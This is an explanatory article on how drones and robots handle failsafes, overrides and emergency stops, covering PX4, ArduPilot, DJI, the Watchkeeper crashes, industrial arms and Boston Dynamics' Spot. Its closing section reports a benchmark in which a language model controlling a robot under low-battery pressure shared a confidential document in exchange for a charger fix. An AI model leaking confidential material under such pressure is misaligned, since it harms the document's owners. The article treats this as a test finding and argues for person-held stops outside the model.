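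DJI is stricter about airspace than about batteries. If a Matrice 4 is flying inside a restricted zone, the app starts a 100-second countdown and then the drone lands. The pilot can steer it sideways, but the throttle and the return button no longer work. DJI presumably disables the throttle because the pilot could otherwise stay in the zone until the battery ran down. The drone may have plenty of charge, so the landing can create a new danger on the ground. However, the pilot can use the countdown to reach a better landing place, up to 1 km away at 10 m/s.

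PX4's documentation gives no reason why the sticks have no effect during the opening hold. One good reason would be that a pilot flying by hand is already moving them, so stick movement doesn't show that the pilot has noticed anything. The nine robot operators who fought their failsafe were overriding it in this way. The drawback is that a pilot who wants to dodge something during the hold may not know to switch modes first.

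On DJI drones, the pilot can cancel a return by pulling the pitch stick all the way back, which makes the drone brake and hover. A pilot who sees the drone heading for a tree will probably do this by instinct. Smaller movements only change the drone's speed, so a twitch of the thumb will not cancel the return.

ArduPilot lets the pilot cancel a failsafe with any change of flight mode, even during a landing on an almost empty battery. This suits a builder who can judge the aircraft's condition better than the software can, for example when the current sensor is badly calibrated. But if there is no second failsafe and the pilot forgets the battery after cancelling the first, the owner may lose the aircraft and anyone underneath may be hurt.

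ArduPilot also takes zero throttle as a sign that a multicopter is on the ground, which is usually correct. If the battery failsafe triggers at zero throttle in Stabilize or Acro, two modes for flying by hand, the software stops the motors. A pilot diving in Acro with the throttle at zero would therefore lose the motors in the air.

Of the three, PX4's way of cancelling seems the best default. It requires a deliberate action on a separate control and stops the drone while the pilot decides. DJI's refusal to let pilots cancel the final landing is also defensible, but only if the battery reading is reliable.

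### What a takeover leaves switched on

Cancelling one failsafe does not necessarily turn off the others. With PX4's double geofence, a pilot can take over after the drone stops at the inner boundary. If the drone then crosses the outer boundary, PX4 still carries out the outer boundary's action, which may be flight termination, as long as it is more severe than the inner boundary's. PX4 also repeats the inner boundary's action each time the drone crosses that boundary. A pilot who has just regained control could reasonably assume that the software will no longer intervene, so the alert should list the limits that still apply.

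A Matrice 4 that starts flying home because it lost its radio link keeps returning after the link is restored, unless the pilot cancels the return. This avoids the kind of sudden handover that happened at Kanoya, where control of the engine went straight back to a lever in the wrong position.

Some failsafes give the pilot more manual control than they asked for. If a PX4 multicopter loses its position estimate while being flown in Position mode, the software switches to Altitude mode, which keeps the height steady but no longer holds the drone in place. Similarly, when the Matrice 4 has neither a good satellite signal nor working cameras, it can't brake or hover by itself and drifts with the wind. The software can't hold a position it doesn't know, but if a pilot lets go of the sticks expecting the drone to stop, it may drift into a building.

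### The glider that kept turning for home

*Could not land!* is a post on ArduPilot's forum by a pilot with 22 years' experience of radio-controlled aircraft who was new to ArduPilot. He had set a wooden powered glider to return home if its battery failsafe triggered. Almost immediately after take-off, he heard a message that the glider had switched to return mode, and it climbed away at full power.

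The pilot switched to manual, but a moment later the glider switched back. He kept selecting manual for the rest of the flight and got about a second of control each time. He brought the glider lower with each cycle and finally forced it into the ground at high speed, breaking only the horizontal stabiliser.

He blamed the battery because its voltage had been dropping badly under load and the returns seemed to coincide with high throttle. He asked how anyone could land while the voltage kept crossing the limit.

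In *Could not land! Forced crash as I fought for control*, another user found a different cause in the log. A return switch was assigned to radio channel 11, where the signal was hovering around 1,800 microseconds, the level at which the autopilot treats the switch as on. Each time the signal rose above that level, the glider turned for home. The pilot then remembered that he had put the return switch on channel 11 and, some days later, had sent a reading of radio signal strength through the same channel.

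The log had also recorded a radio command, not a battery failsafe, as the reason for every mode change. The pilot had noticed this and assumed that the log was wrong. The speed of the cycle also suggested that the battery failsafe was not the cause, because ArduPilot's multicopter documentation gives a default delay of ten seconds for low voltage. The reply confirmed that the battery failsafe changes the mode only once.

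### Stopping a failsafe from triggering repeatedly

Designers do face the problem the pilot thought he had. Suppose a three-cell battery measures 11.2 V at rest and has a resistance of 30 milliohms, and the failsafe triggers below 10.5 V.

| Throttle | Current | Voltage | Below 10.5 V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 A | 11.2 V | No |
| Cruise | 10 A | 10.9 V | No |
| Full | 30 A | 10.3 V | Yes |

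A simple low-voltage trigger would start a return whenever the pilot opened the throttle fully. If the return began with a full-power climb, the climb would keep the voltage low and the failsafe active. The pilot could take over and close the throttle, but the next burst of power would start another return.

A ten-second delay prevents a five-second burst from triggering a return, but a fifteen-second climb still triggers one. The delay also applies in a real emergency, and at Tilbury ten seconds would have been too long.

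Hysteresis, which means using different thresholds to trigger and clear the failsafe, works only if the gap between them is wide enough. If the failsafe triggers at 10.5 V and clears at 10.8 V, it will clear as soon as the glider settles into a cruise at 10.9 V, and the cycle of triggering and clearing will continue. To prevent this, the clearing threshold has to be above 11.2 V. A draining battery will never reach that voltage in flight, so the failsafe stays on until somebody changes the battery.

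A latching failsafe triggers once and does not reset itself. Latching suits a battery because lost charge does not come back during a flight. But in ArduPilot, a pilot who cancels a false alarm at the start of the flight gets no automatic return when the battery really is low. A second failsafe set at a lower battery level mostly solves this problem. ArduPilot can also monitor several batteries, each with its own failsafe, so a different battery may trigger a second takeover in the same flight.

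Hysteresis is more useful for a quantity that can recover, such as wind speed or signal strength. It would have helped the glider pilot. If the return switch had turned on above 1,800 microseconds and off only below 1,700, a signal wavering by a few microseconds would have caused only one return, and manual mode would then have stayed selected. That return would still have been false, and only separate channels for the two functions would have prevented it.

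After the crash, the pilot wanted "a proper master override" that would keep him in control. He had a disarm switch, which stops the motor, and thought of using it, but could not remember whether it would also disable the control surfaces. It doesn't, and he wrote afterwards that he could have glided down gently.

### How a Watchkeeper lands

The British Army's Watchkeeper has a master override, and crews were using it when they lost two aircraft, just over a year apart.

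Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 11 m and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Its crew sends commands from a ground station, and an onboard computer moves the control surfaces and carries out the landing.

The computer can also abort a landing and send the aircraft around again. The UK Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) lists 21 causes of an abort, including a poor position fix, a lost link and a command from the crew. Twelve of these causes have their own override, which the crew can select before the approach. The names of two overrides were swapped, which was a known problem, so a crew that wanted to ignore a ground-proximity abort had to select "altitude deviation". Master override blocks every automatic abort, leaving only the crew's manual abort.

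The computer has to recognise when the aircraft has landed. An earlier drone, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear to detect this. Some of those switches had failed, and Watchkeeper had to use rough airstrips that could damage them, so its maker, Thales, relied on software instead. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose wheel, but only to keep the laser and radar from operating on the ground.

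In a normal landing, the software starts checking for a touchdown when two laser altimeters put the aircraft 1 m above the runway. It subtracts the pitch rate, in degrees per second, from a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared. If the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the software registers a touchdown. A real landing produces both an upward jolt and a falling nose, but if the nose drops fast enough, the result can exceed 7 without any jolt.

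After a confirmed touchdown, the tail surfaces push the nose down to press the nose wheel onto the runway for steering. In the air, the same movement puts the aircraft into a dive.

### WK031, October 2014

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was flying the Watchkeeper drone WK031 from West Wales Airport on a training flight. The flight was to end after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were on the way. One of the aircraft's datalinks dropped out four times and reconnected by itself. FlightGlobal summarised these findings when the government published the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016).

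The crew doubted that the laser altimeters would work well over a wet runway. They knew that a height discrepancy between the altimeters would abort the landing, so they selected the override for that condition. They then selected master override as well.

The landing radar locked on and the approach continued. In turbulence 10 to 15 ft above the ground, the software wrongly registered a touchdown. The tail surfaces pushed the nose down and the aircraft dived into the ground.

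The ground station indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the tower's radio frequency. When they realised that the datalink was gone, they tried to cut the engine, but the command had no effect.

Master override blocked the aborts and also changed when the software began checking for touchdown. If the altimeters fail or disagree late in an approach, master override makes the software ignore both and start checking at 20 m instead of 1 m, to allow for errors in the satellite position. The Defence Safety Authority links the loss of WK031 to a false touchdown detected after this earlier check had begun. The aircraft was then at 10 to 15 ft (about 3 to 4.5 m), too high for the software to register a touchdown in a normal landing.

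The crew were worried about a bad altimeter reading, so they chose an override that would let the landing continue despite it. The override also lengthened the period in which turbulence could register as a touchdown, and the aircraft was flying through turbulence at the time.

### WK006, November 2015

WK006 took off from Boscombe Down, in Wiltshire, at 11:06 on 2 November 2015, on a practice flight for two newly qualified operators. Visibility was 150 m in fog, and the forecast improvement did not come. When the crew brought the aircraft back in the afternoon, the landing radar was not working, so the aircraft had to land by satellite positioning.

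The crew selected the altitude deviation override, following the instructions for low cloud on their reference cards. This blocked the ground-proximity abort. The laser altimeters switched on more than 300 ft up, and their beams reflected off the cloud just below the aircraft. The altimeters read less than 1 m, so the software started checking for a touchdown.

The software then applied another safeguard, which aborts the landing if the aircraft does not start rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of that point. It aborted the landing on the first and second approaches, and both times the crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which does not mention the altimeters.

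This abort has no override of its own. The crew discussed it with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected master override before the third approach.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 362 ft | Altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the software starts looking for a touchdown |
| 61 | Not given | Nose drops to meet the glide path, and the software registers a touchdown |
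| 59 | Not given | Time limit expires, but master override blocks the abort |
| 58.5 | 325 ft | Software records that the aircraft is on the ground |
| 22.5 | 136 ft | Software finds an altimeter discrepancy and discards both altimeters, but master override blocks the abort |
| 1.7 | 23 ft | Levelling-off stage begins, and the software skips straight to its post-landing actions |
| 0 | 0 ft | Aircraft hits the runway, 35 degrees nose down |

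The aircraft slid about 120 m and was beyond economical repair. Nobody was hurt.

The software discarded the altimeters but kept its record that the aircraft was on the ground, which it had inferred from them. That record had latched more than half a minute earlier. Latching suits a low battery, but whether an aircraft is on the ground can change, and in this case the record was wrong from the start. Software that discards a sensor should also recheck whatever it inferred from that sensor.

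The crew could have saved the aircraft for most of that last minute by aborting manually. Master override leaves the manual abort working, and any abort resets the record to "in air". But the timeout message gave them little reason to abort, because it had appeared on both earlier approaches and they had selected master override to get past it. With cloud below 100 ft and visibility of 200 m, they could not check visually.

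The crew also had no urgent need to land. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five. The captain told the inquiry that he felt pressure to land within the crew's duty period, but more than three hours of it remained. The runway slot ended at 16:00, and an extension would probably have been available. The recordings contain no discussion of waiting for a gap in the weather.

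The inquiry found three causes: there was cloud where the laser altimeters switched on, the software used their readings at that point, and its logic was flawed. The software did not check the laser readings against the barometric or satellite height, either of which would have revealed an error of about 110 m. The manufacturer gave the altimeters' effective range as 50 m at most, so any reading taken at the drone's height was suspect. The inquiry recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown or start its post-landing actions in the air.

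### One switch to disable everything

The strongest case for a master override comes from WK006's first two approaches. The aircraft aborted both because of false readings, and it would have kept aborting for as long as the cloud stayed there. Thales recommended a master override for cases where another go-around could increase the risk to life. This flight was not such a case because the aircraft had about nine hours of fuel, but with only an hour's fuel left, the crew would have needed some way to make it land.

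The objection is that a crew cannot easily tell what else the switch turns off. Each crew was dealing with one problem, an unreliable altimeter or a puzzling timeout, but chose a control that affected every automatic abort. On WK006's last approach, that control blocked the abort for the timeout and then, at 136 ft, the abort for the altimeter discrepancy. Either abort would have sent the aircraft around again before it reached the point where it dived.

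Narrower overrides might have saved WK006. If Thales had provided a separate override for the timeout and the crew had selected only that, the altimeter discrepancy should still have aborted the third approach. But the discrepancy abort also has an override, and a crew trying to get past a third abort could have selected that next. The crew needed a way to reject the altimeters from the start of the approach. The software would then have ignored the readings of less than 1 m and started looking for a touchdown at 20 m by satellite height. That would have exposed WK006 to the kind of false touchdown that destroyed WK031, but only for the last few seconds of the approach.

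It also matters who is in control after the override. When the glider pilot selected manual, control passed to someone who could see the aircraft and steer it. Watchkeeper's master override left the same software flying with fewer checks, and the crew could neither see the aircraft nor move its controls.

A master switch is therefore much easier to justify on a drone that somebody can fly by hand. If nobody can, the switch should leave at least one check active that does not depend on the suspect sensor. For Watchkeeper, that check could block any post-landing action while satellite positioning shows the aircraft well above the runway. It would not have restricted the crew in an emergency, because no emergency requires nose-wheel steering at 23 ft.

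The override should also expire. WK006's crew selected the altitude deviation override for the first approach, and it stayed on for the rest of the flight. If an override lasted for only one landing attempt, the crew would have to decide again before the next, using what they had learned.

### A stop command that does nothing

Pilots sometimes want to overrule a drone by ending its flight, but that command may not work either. WK031's crew sent it after the datalink was lost. On other drones, the designer has deliberately blocked the command.

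PX4 users can choose flight termination as the response to crossing a geofence, but a separate safety setting disables termination by default because it is dangerous. If a user selects "Terminate" without changing that setting, the drone will not shut down at the boundary. The default protects beginners from a careless menu choice, but it could be disastrous for someone who has promised an aviation authority that the drone cannot leave its area. That user should test the termination output on the ground with the propellers off.

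On the Matrice 4, the pilot can stop the motors in flight with a particular combination of stick movements, but according to the manual this is for when the flight controller has detected a critical error. If the drone enforces this condition, a startled pilot can't easily cut the power to a drone that is landing itself, which is what the pilot at Lode did. It would also prevent a pilot from stopping the motors of a drone heading for a crowd, unless the flight controller had detected such an error.

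A termination command that passes through the main flight computer depends on the same computer that the pilot may be trying to overrule. A separate receiver and power cut-off avoid this dependence, but they add weight and can fail, bringing down a healthy drone.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's regulation on drone design, 2019/945, requires some drones to give the pilot a way to end the flight that does not depend on the automatic flight controls. The requirement applies to untethered drones in classes C5 and C6, which are for certain higher-risk operations.

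For lower-risk flights in the "open" category, the companion regulation, 2019/947, requires the remote pilot to be able to keep control of the aircraft, except when the link is lost. It does not specify which failsafes the pilot must be able to cancel. Under EASA's guidance, an operation is not autonomous just because an emergency procedure or a lost link prevents the pilot from intervening during part of the flight. Flight termination can therefore be compatible with defining the remote pilot as someone who can intervene at any time.

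The main US rule for small drones, Part 107, is similarly general. The remote pilot must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to comply with the rules, and must ensure that it poses no undue hazard to others if control is lost for any reason. The rule does not require the drone to return, land or respond in any other particular way when the link is lost, so the pilot chooses the response and is responsible for it.

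In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a further rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Any final rule may differ from the proposal. The agency expects the aircraft to be highly automated, with simplified controls and very little manual input, and a flight coordinator to supervise them instead of steering. Much like a Watchkeeper crew, the coordinator would be able to send commands but not fly the aircraft by hand.

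## Designing stop controls for ground robots

The designer of a ground robot has to decide who can stop it, what happens to its power and who can start it again. Legged robots make these decisions harder because they need power to stand.

### Who can stop an industrial robot, and who can restart it

| Rank | Instruction | Who or what gives it | Who may reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency stop | A person, using a dedicated control | A person, by releasing that control |
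| 2 | Protective stop | A sensor or the robot's safety system | A person, or the safety system once the danger has passed |
| 3 | Ordinary command | The operator or a program | No reset needed |

A lower level cannot undo a higher one. If a worker presses the emergency stop while someone is in the robot's safety zone, the robot stays stopped after the zone clears, and its program cannot move it.

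ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, has the same rules on precedence and restarting as the ABB manual described earlier. It also requires that the emergency stop be available at all times and that a person reset it at the control that triggered it.

Protective stops, which Universal Robots calls safeguard stops on its arms, allow more choice in how the robot restarts. A light curtain or scanner typically triggers one, and the arm can then either resume automatically or wait for a manual reset.

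Whether a robot's stop should reset automatically or manually depends on what the sensor can detect. A light curtain across the entrance to a robot's enclosure detects people only as they walk through it. Once they are inside, the beam is clear, and an automatic reset would restart the robot beside them. A scanner that covers the whole floor keeps detecting them, so an automatic reset is more reasonable. A manual reset button should be outside the enclosure, where nobody inside can reach it and the person pressing it can see the whole area.

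Some robot arms let the person beside them reset them after a protective stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a setting that lets a user resume work by pushing the arm, if its tool is inside a zone set up for working with people. The person at risk then decides when the arm moves, but they may not notice a colleague on the other side.

A fatal accident in Alabama shows why it matters who can restart a robot. In June 2016, an assembly line at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory, stopped, and four workers entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot was stationary when they went in, but it restarted and crushed a 20-year-old woman. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited the company for violations that included letting workers enter without shutting down the machinery and securing its power. If the person inside padlocks the power switch and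 keeps the key, the protection doesn't depend on anyone else, as it would with a manual reset outside the station, which someone could press too early.

Doosan warns that an emergency stop should supplement other safeguards, not replace them. It works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. Standard Bots' *Safety* lists stopping times about a second longer for a stop pressed on a tablet or in a browser than for one wired to the robot, and the tablet and browser times depend on the network. An arm moving at 1 m/s would travel about another metre in that extra second.

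### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them:

- **Category 0:** power is removed immediately.
- **Category 1:** the robot makes a controlled stop, and then its power is removed.
- **Category 2:** the robot makes a controlled stop and its power stays on.

Suppose an arm is carrying a 10 kg part at 1 m/s, half a metre above a bench. It can slow down at 2 m/s², and its brakes take 0.1 s to grip.

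In a Category 0 stop, the arm travels 10 cm before the brakes grip. It also sags during that time, by about 5 cm in free fall but less with friction in the gears. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. This deviation could do harm if the path runs close to a fixture or somebody's hand, but not if the arm is half a metre above an empty bench.

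In a Category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm to a halt over half a second and 25 cm, keeping it on its path. The brakes can engage before the power is cut, so the arm need not sag. A Category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way, but the motors stay powered to hold it up.

| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path while stopping | May deviate | As programmed | As programmed |
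| What holds the arm afterwards | Brakes | Brakes | Motors |
| Needs a working controller to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed for an emergency stop | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row comes from ISO 13850, which limits emergency stops to Categories 0 and 1 (*Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots*, Elektor Magazine).

None of the stop categories determines what happens to the part in the gripper. If the gripper is an electromagnet that loses power along with the arm, the part falls and hits the bench a third of a second later at 3.1 m/s. A Category 1 stop would only delay the drop until the arm was still. The designer can prevent the drop by using a gripper that springs hold closed or by giving the gripper its own power supply.

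Universal Robots uses Category 1 for its emergency stop, which seems the best choice for this arm. Category 1's weakness is that it relies on the controller for another half second, so the company uses Category 0 if the robot exceeds a safety limit or part of its safety system fails. A designer can also have a timer cut the power if a controlled stop takes too long.

A category 2 stop suits a worker who reaches in every minute to collect a finished part, because the arm can continue as soon as the worker steps back. But the worker may be leaning under a 10 kg part that only the motors are holding up. The safety system therefore has to monitor the stopped arm and, if the arm moves, cut the power so that the brakes engage.

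After a Category 0 or 1 stop, the brakes hold the arm in place, even if it has pinned somebody. Rescuers therefore need a way to release the brakes by hand, and they have to support the arm first or it will drop.

The third edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, was published in February 2025 and has separate clauses for three kinds of stop (ISO, 2025). A normal stop ends work safely, an operational stop pauses it with the power still on, and an emergency stop is for danger. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, a normal stop should not release the load unintentionally and is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Operators who have no other convenient way to stop a robot will probably press the emergency stop button even when there is no emergency.

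### Why a legged robot can't just switch off

Cutting power to a legged robot makes it fall, because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. A factory arm is bolted down and has brakes to hold it up when its power is cut.

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, weighs about 40 kg with its optional arm. The company's *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) warns that Spot cannot stand or balance once its motors lose power, and may tip over on a slope or stairs. In a Category 0 stop, the arm goes limp instead of locking as a factory arm would. Boston Dynamics explains that a stiff arm could flail during a fall or keep the robot from settling into a stable position.

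The stop takes up to 200 ms to respond. At 1 m/s, Spot would walk only 20 cm in that time, but operators should leave at least 1.2 m clear in front and behind, and 2 m on each side. The extra distance presumably allows for the fall and for the arm, which is nearly a metre long and can swing out in any direction. Someone standing a metre to Spot's side could be in more danger during the stop than before it.

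If a 1.7 m tall humanoid toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s (√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7)). A real humanoid would probably land more slowly because its knees fold without power, but people nearby would still have to stay at least its own height away.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* gives programs that control Spot three stop levels:

- CUT removes motor power immediately.
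- SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes Spot try to stop and sit down before it removes the power.
- NONE allows the motors to have power but does not turn them on.

The first two resemble Categories 0 and 1. Spot's nearest equivalent to Category 2 would be standing still under power, which requires its balance software to keep working.

Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages developers to have Spot sit before cutting motor power where possible, because an abrupt cut makes it fall. Sitting first is the better default, but it takes time, and the legs keep moving until the robot is down. If somebody's hand is caught in a leg joint, cutting power immediately may be safer. Operators therefore need both options and need to know which one a given button triggers.

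### A stop that triggers when messages stop

Spot's E-Stop Service also works as a link-loss failsafe. The developer lists the devices or programs that must supervise the robot, and each has to keep checking in. Spot allows motor power only if all of them have checked in recently and none is signaling a stop.

At each check-in, Spot sends a number, and the supervising program has to return it with every binary digit flipped. A frozen program that repeated its last message would give the wrong answer, and the timeout would keep running.

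The protection depends on the timeout. With a 5 s timeout, a robot walking at 1 m/s could travel 5 m after its last check-in. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 s (about 18 hours) for the main supervising program, which would provide little protection. Since version 3.3, developers have also been able to run Spot without this service.

If a second program sets up its own emergency stop while Spot is standing, the robot could fall. The new list of supervising programs cancels the old one, and Spot responds as if one of the programs had sent CUT. Boston Dynamics recommends switching the motors off before setup.

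### Which program may command Spot

Several programs can be connected to Spot at once, such as an operator's tablet and an automatic inspection program. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that a program needs a lease to move the robot, and only one program can hold the lease for a given part of the robot at a time. Spot rejects movement commands from the others, although they can still read its cameras.

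The program controlling Spot must keep renewing its lease. If it stops renewing, another program can take over, but if none does, the original program regains control as soon as it reconnects. Boston Dynamics advises sending short-lived commands repeatedly so that Spot doesn't keep carrying out an old one while the program is disconnected.

A program can also take a lease by force. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a person who knows what they are taking control from.

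Each lease to control Spot has a number, and the highest number takes priority. Suppose an operator's tablet holds lease 4 and an inspection program takes over with lease 5. The program can delegate walking to Spot's navigation software under lease 5.1. If the operator then pushes the joystick, Spot rejects the command because 4 is lower than 5. The operator may think the robot has failed, so the tablet should show what is controlling the robot and how to take back control.

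The lease is separate from the emergency stop. Boston Dynamics' conditions for motor power do not include holding the lease, so the operator's tablet, if it is one of the supervising devices, should still be able to stop the robot. This division is sensible because it avoids the danger of two programs steering at once while still letting a second person stop the robot, which is safer than relying on one.

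### What Spot does when its battery runs low

Spot has two responses to a low battery, much like a drone that returns and then lands. During an automatic mission, it can walk to an available dock, recharge and then continue, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Dock* (2020). Boston Dynamics' *Mission Service* gives returning to base on a low battery as an example of behaviour that developers can program, so operators can't assume that every mission includes it.

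The second response does not depend on the mission. Spot sits down and powers off when its charge falls below the level it needs to operate, according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*. The page does not give that level, so an operator planning a long route would have to find it elsewhere or by testing.

Sitting down is a poor response on a staircase. Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, a reseller's summary, describes a change that makes Spot leave the stairs before sitting down when its battery is critically low or it loses its link. It generally walks down unless it has already reached the top landing. Users can turn this behavior off. The robot needs enough charge to get off the stairs, so the low-battery response has to trigger earlier than it would on flat ground.

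Spot also sits down and powers off by default if it loses its link. That may leave it somewhere people cannot reach, so AutoReturn can instead walk it back the way it came. Only the user driving can enable this, and it does not carry over if someone else takes control.

Spot's emergency-stop timeout overrides AutoReturn, which walks the robot back to regain its signal. If Spot has to walk 30 m at 0.5 m/s, the return takes a minute. With a 20 s timeout, it will sit down after about 10 m, still out of contact. The timeout would have to exceed a minute for Spot to get back, but Boston Dynamics recommends keeping it as short as possible because the robot is walking unsupervised. The company says AutoReturn may not suit users who need a strict timeout.

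AutoReturn's distance limit can also be misleading because it restricts only the straight-line distance between where Spot lost the link and where it ends up. On a path with hairpin bends, a 10 m limit could allow a much longer walk.

Later software makes it easier to combine these responses. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* describe a Keepalive Service, out of testing since version 4.1.0, that lets a program set one or more actions for the robot to take if the program stops checking in. A developer could use it to make the robot give a warning before it stops. That sequence would need the same tests as a drone's combined failsafes.

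### A safety standard for robots that balance

Existing standards do not fully cover mobile robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, notes in its summary of a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balancing robots.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, meaning the responsible committee has begun consulting on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timetable. On that schedule, the standard would be published around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

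The draft covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It excludes robots used in homes or places open to the public, and robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls. Spot would seem to be covered during an automatic inspection but not when somebody drives it by joystick, even though it falls over the same way in both cases. A second part will cover how companies install such robots in a workplace.

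Until ISO publishes the standard, buyers cannot request a certificate of compliance, but they can ask the manufacturer what the robot does at each stop level, how far it can fall and whether it will have enough charge left to finish sitting down.

### Robots run by language models

A language model can also command a robot by choosing from a list of actions, such as driving forward or taking a photograph. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Andon Labs with a small wheeled robot that had to help deliver butter in an office. Six models each attempted six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent. Three people using the same controls averaged 95 per cent, without being told about the tasks or layout beforehand. Newer models may do considerably better.

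One task required the robot to wait for a person to take the butter before returning to its dock. The models managed this in 10 per cent of runs. In one run, Grok 4 sent the robot to dock six seconds after announcing the delivery, before anyone had confirmed taking the butter.

The researchers also let the battery run low and made the model believe the charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger if the model shared a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood the document was confidential. Without a comparison at full charge, the example cannot show whether the low battery made any difference.

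In another low-battery episode, the robot repeatedly failed to dock. eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and quotes its increasingly theatrical log, including the phrase "SYSTEM MELTDOWN". For a designer, the main problem is that the robot had no useful alternative to trying again, although the log attracted most of the attention. A simple rule could have made the robot stop after a few failed attempts and call a person.

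A low-battery rule should sit outside the model. In Butter-Bench, the robot's own software handled route planning and obstacle avoidance, but the model had to choose to check the battery and dock. The paper describes no separate rule for returning on a low battery. That is acceptable for a small wheeled robot, which stops when its battery is empty, but a legged robot would also need something like Spot's automatic sit.

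Stairs were a more serious hazard. The models drove the robot towards stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Even then, a model drove the robot over the edge while moving closer to photograph some stairs and warn people about them, because it could not control the robot precisely enough. A sensor that stops the wheels at an edge, whatever the model commands, would be better protection than more instructions.

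A developer could put a language model in charge of Spot by giving the model's program the lease. In the simplest set-up, that program would also send the emergency stop's check-ins, so Spot would keep its motor power for as long as the program was running, even if the model was walking it towards a drop. One of the emergency stop's supervisors should be a separate device held by a person, so that the person can stop the robot without relying on the model.
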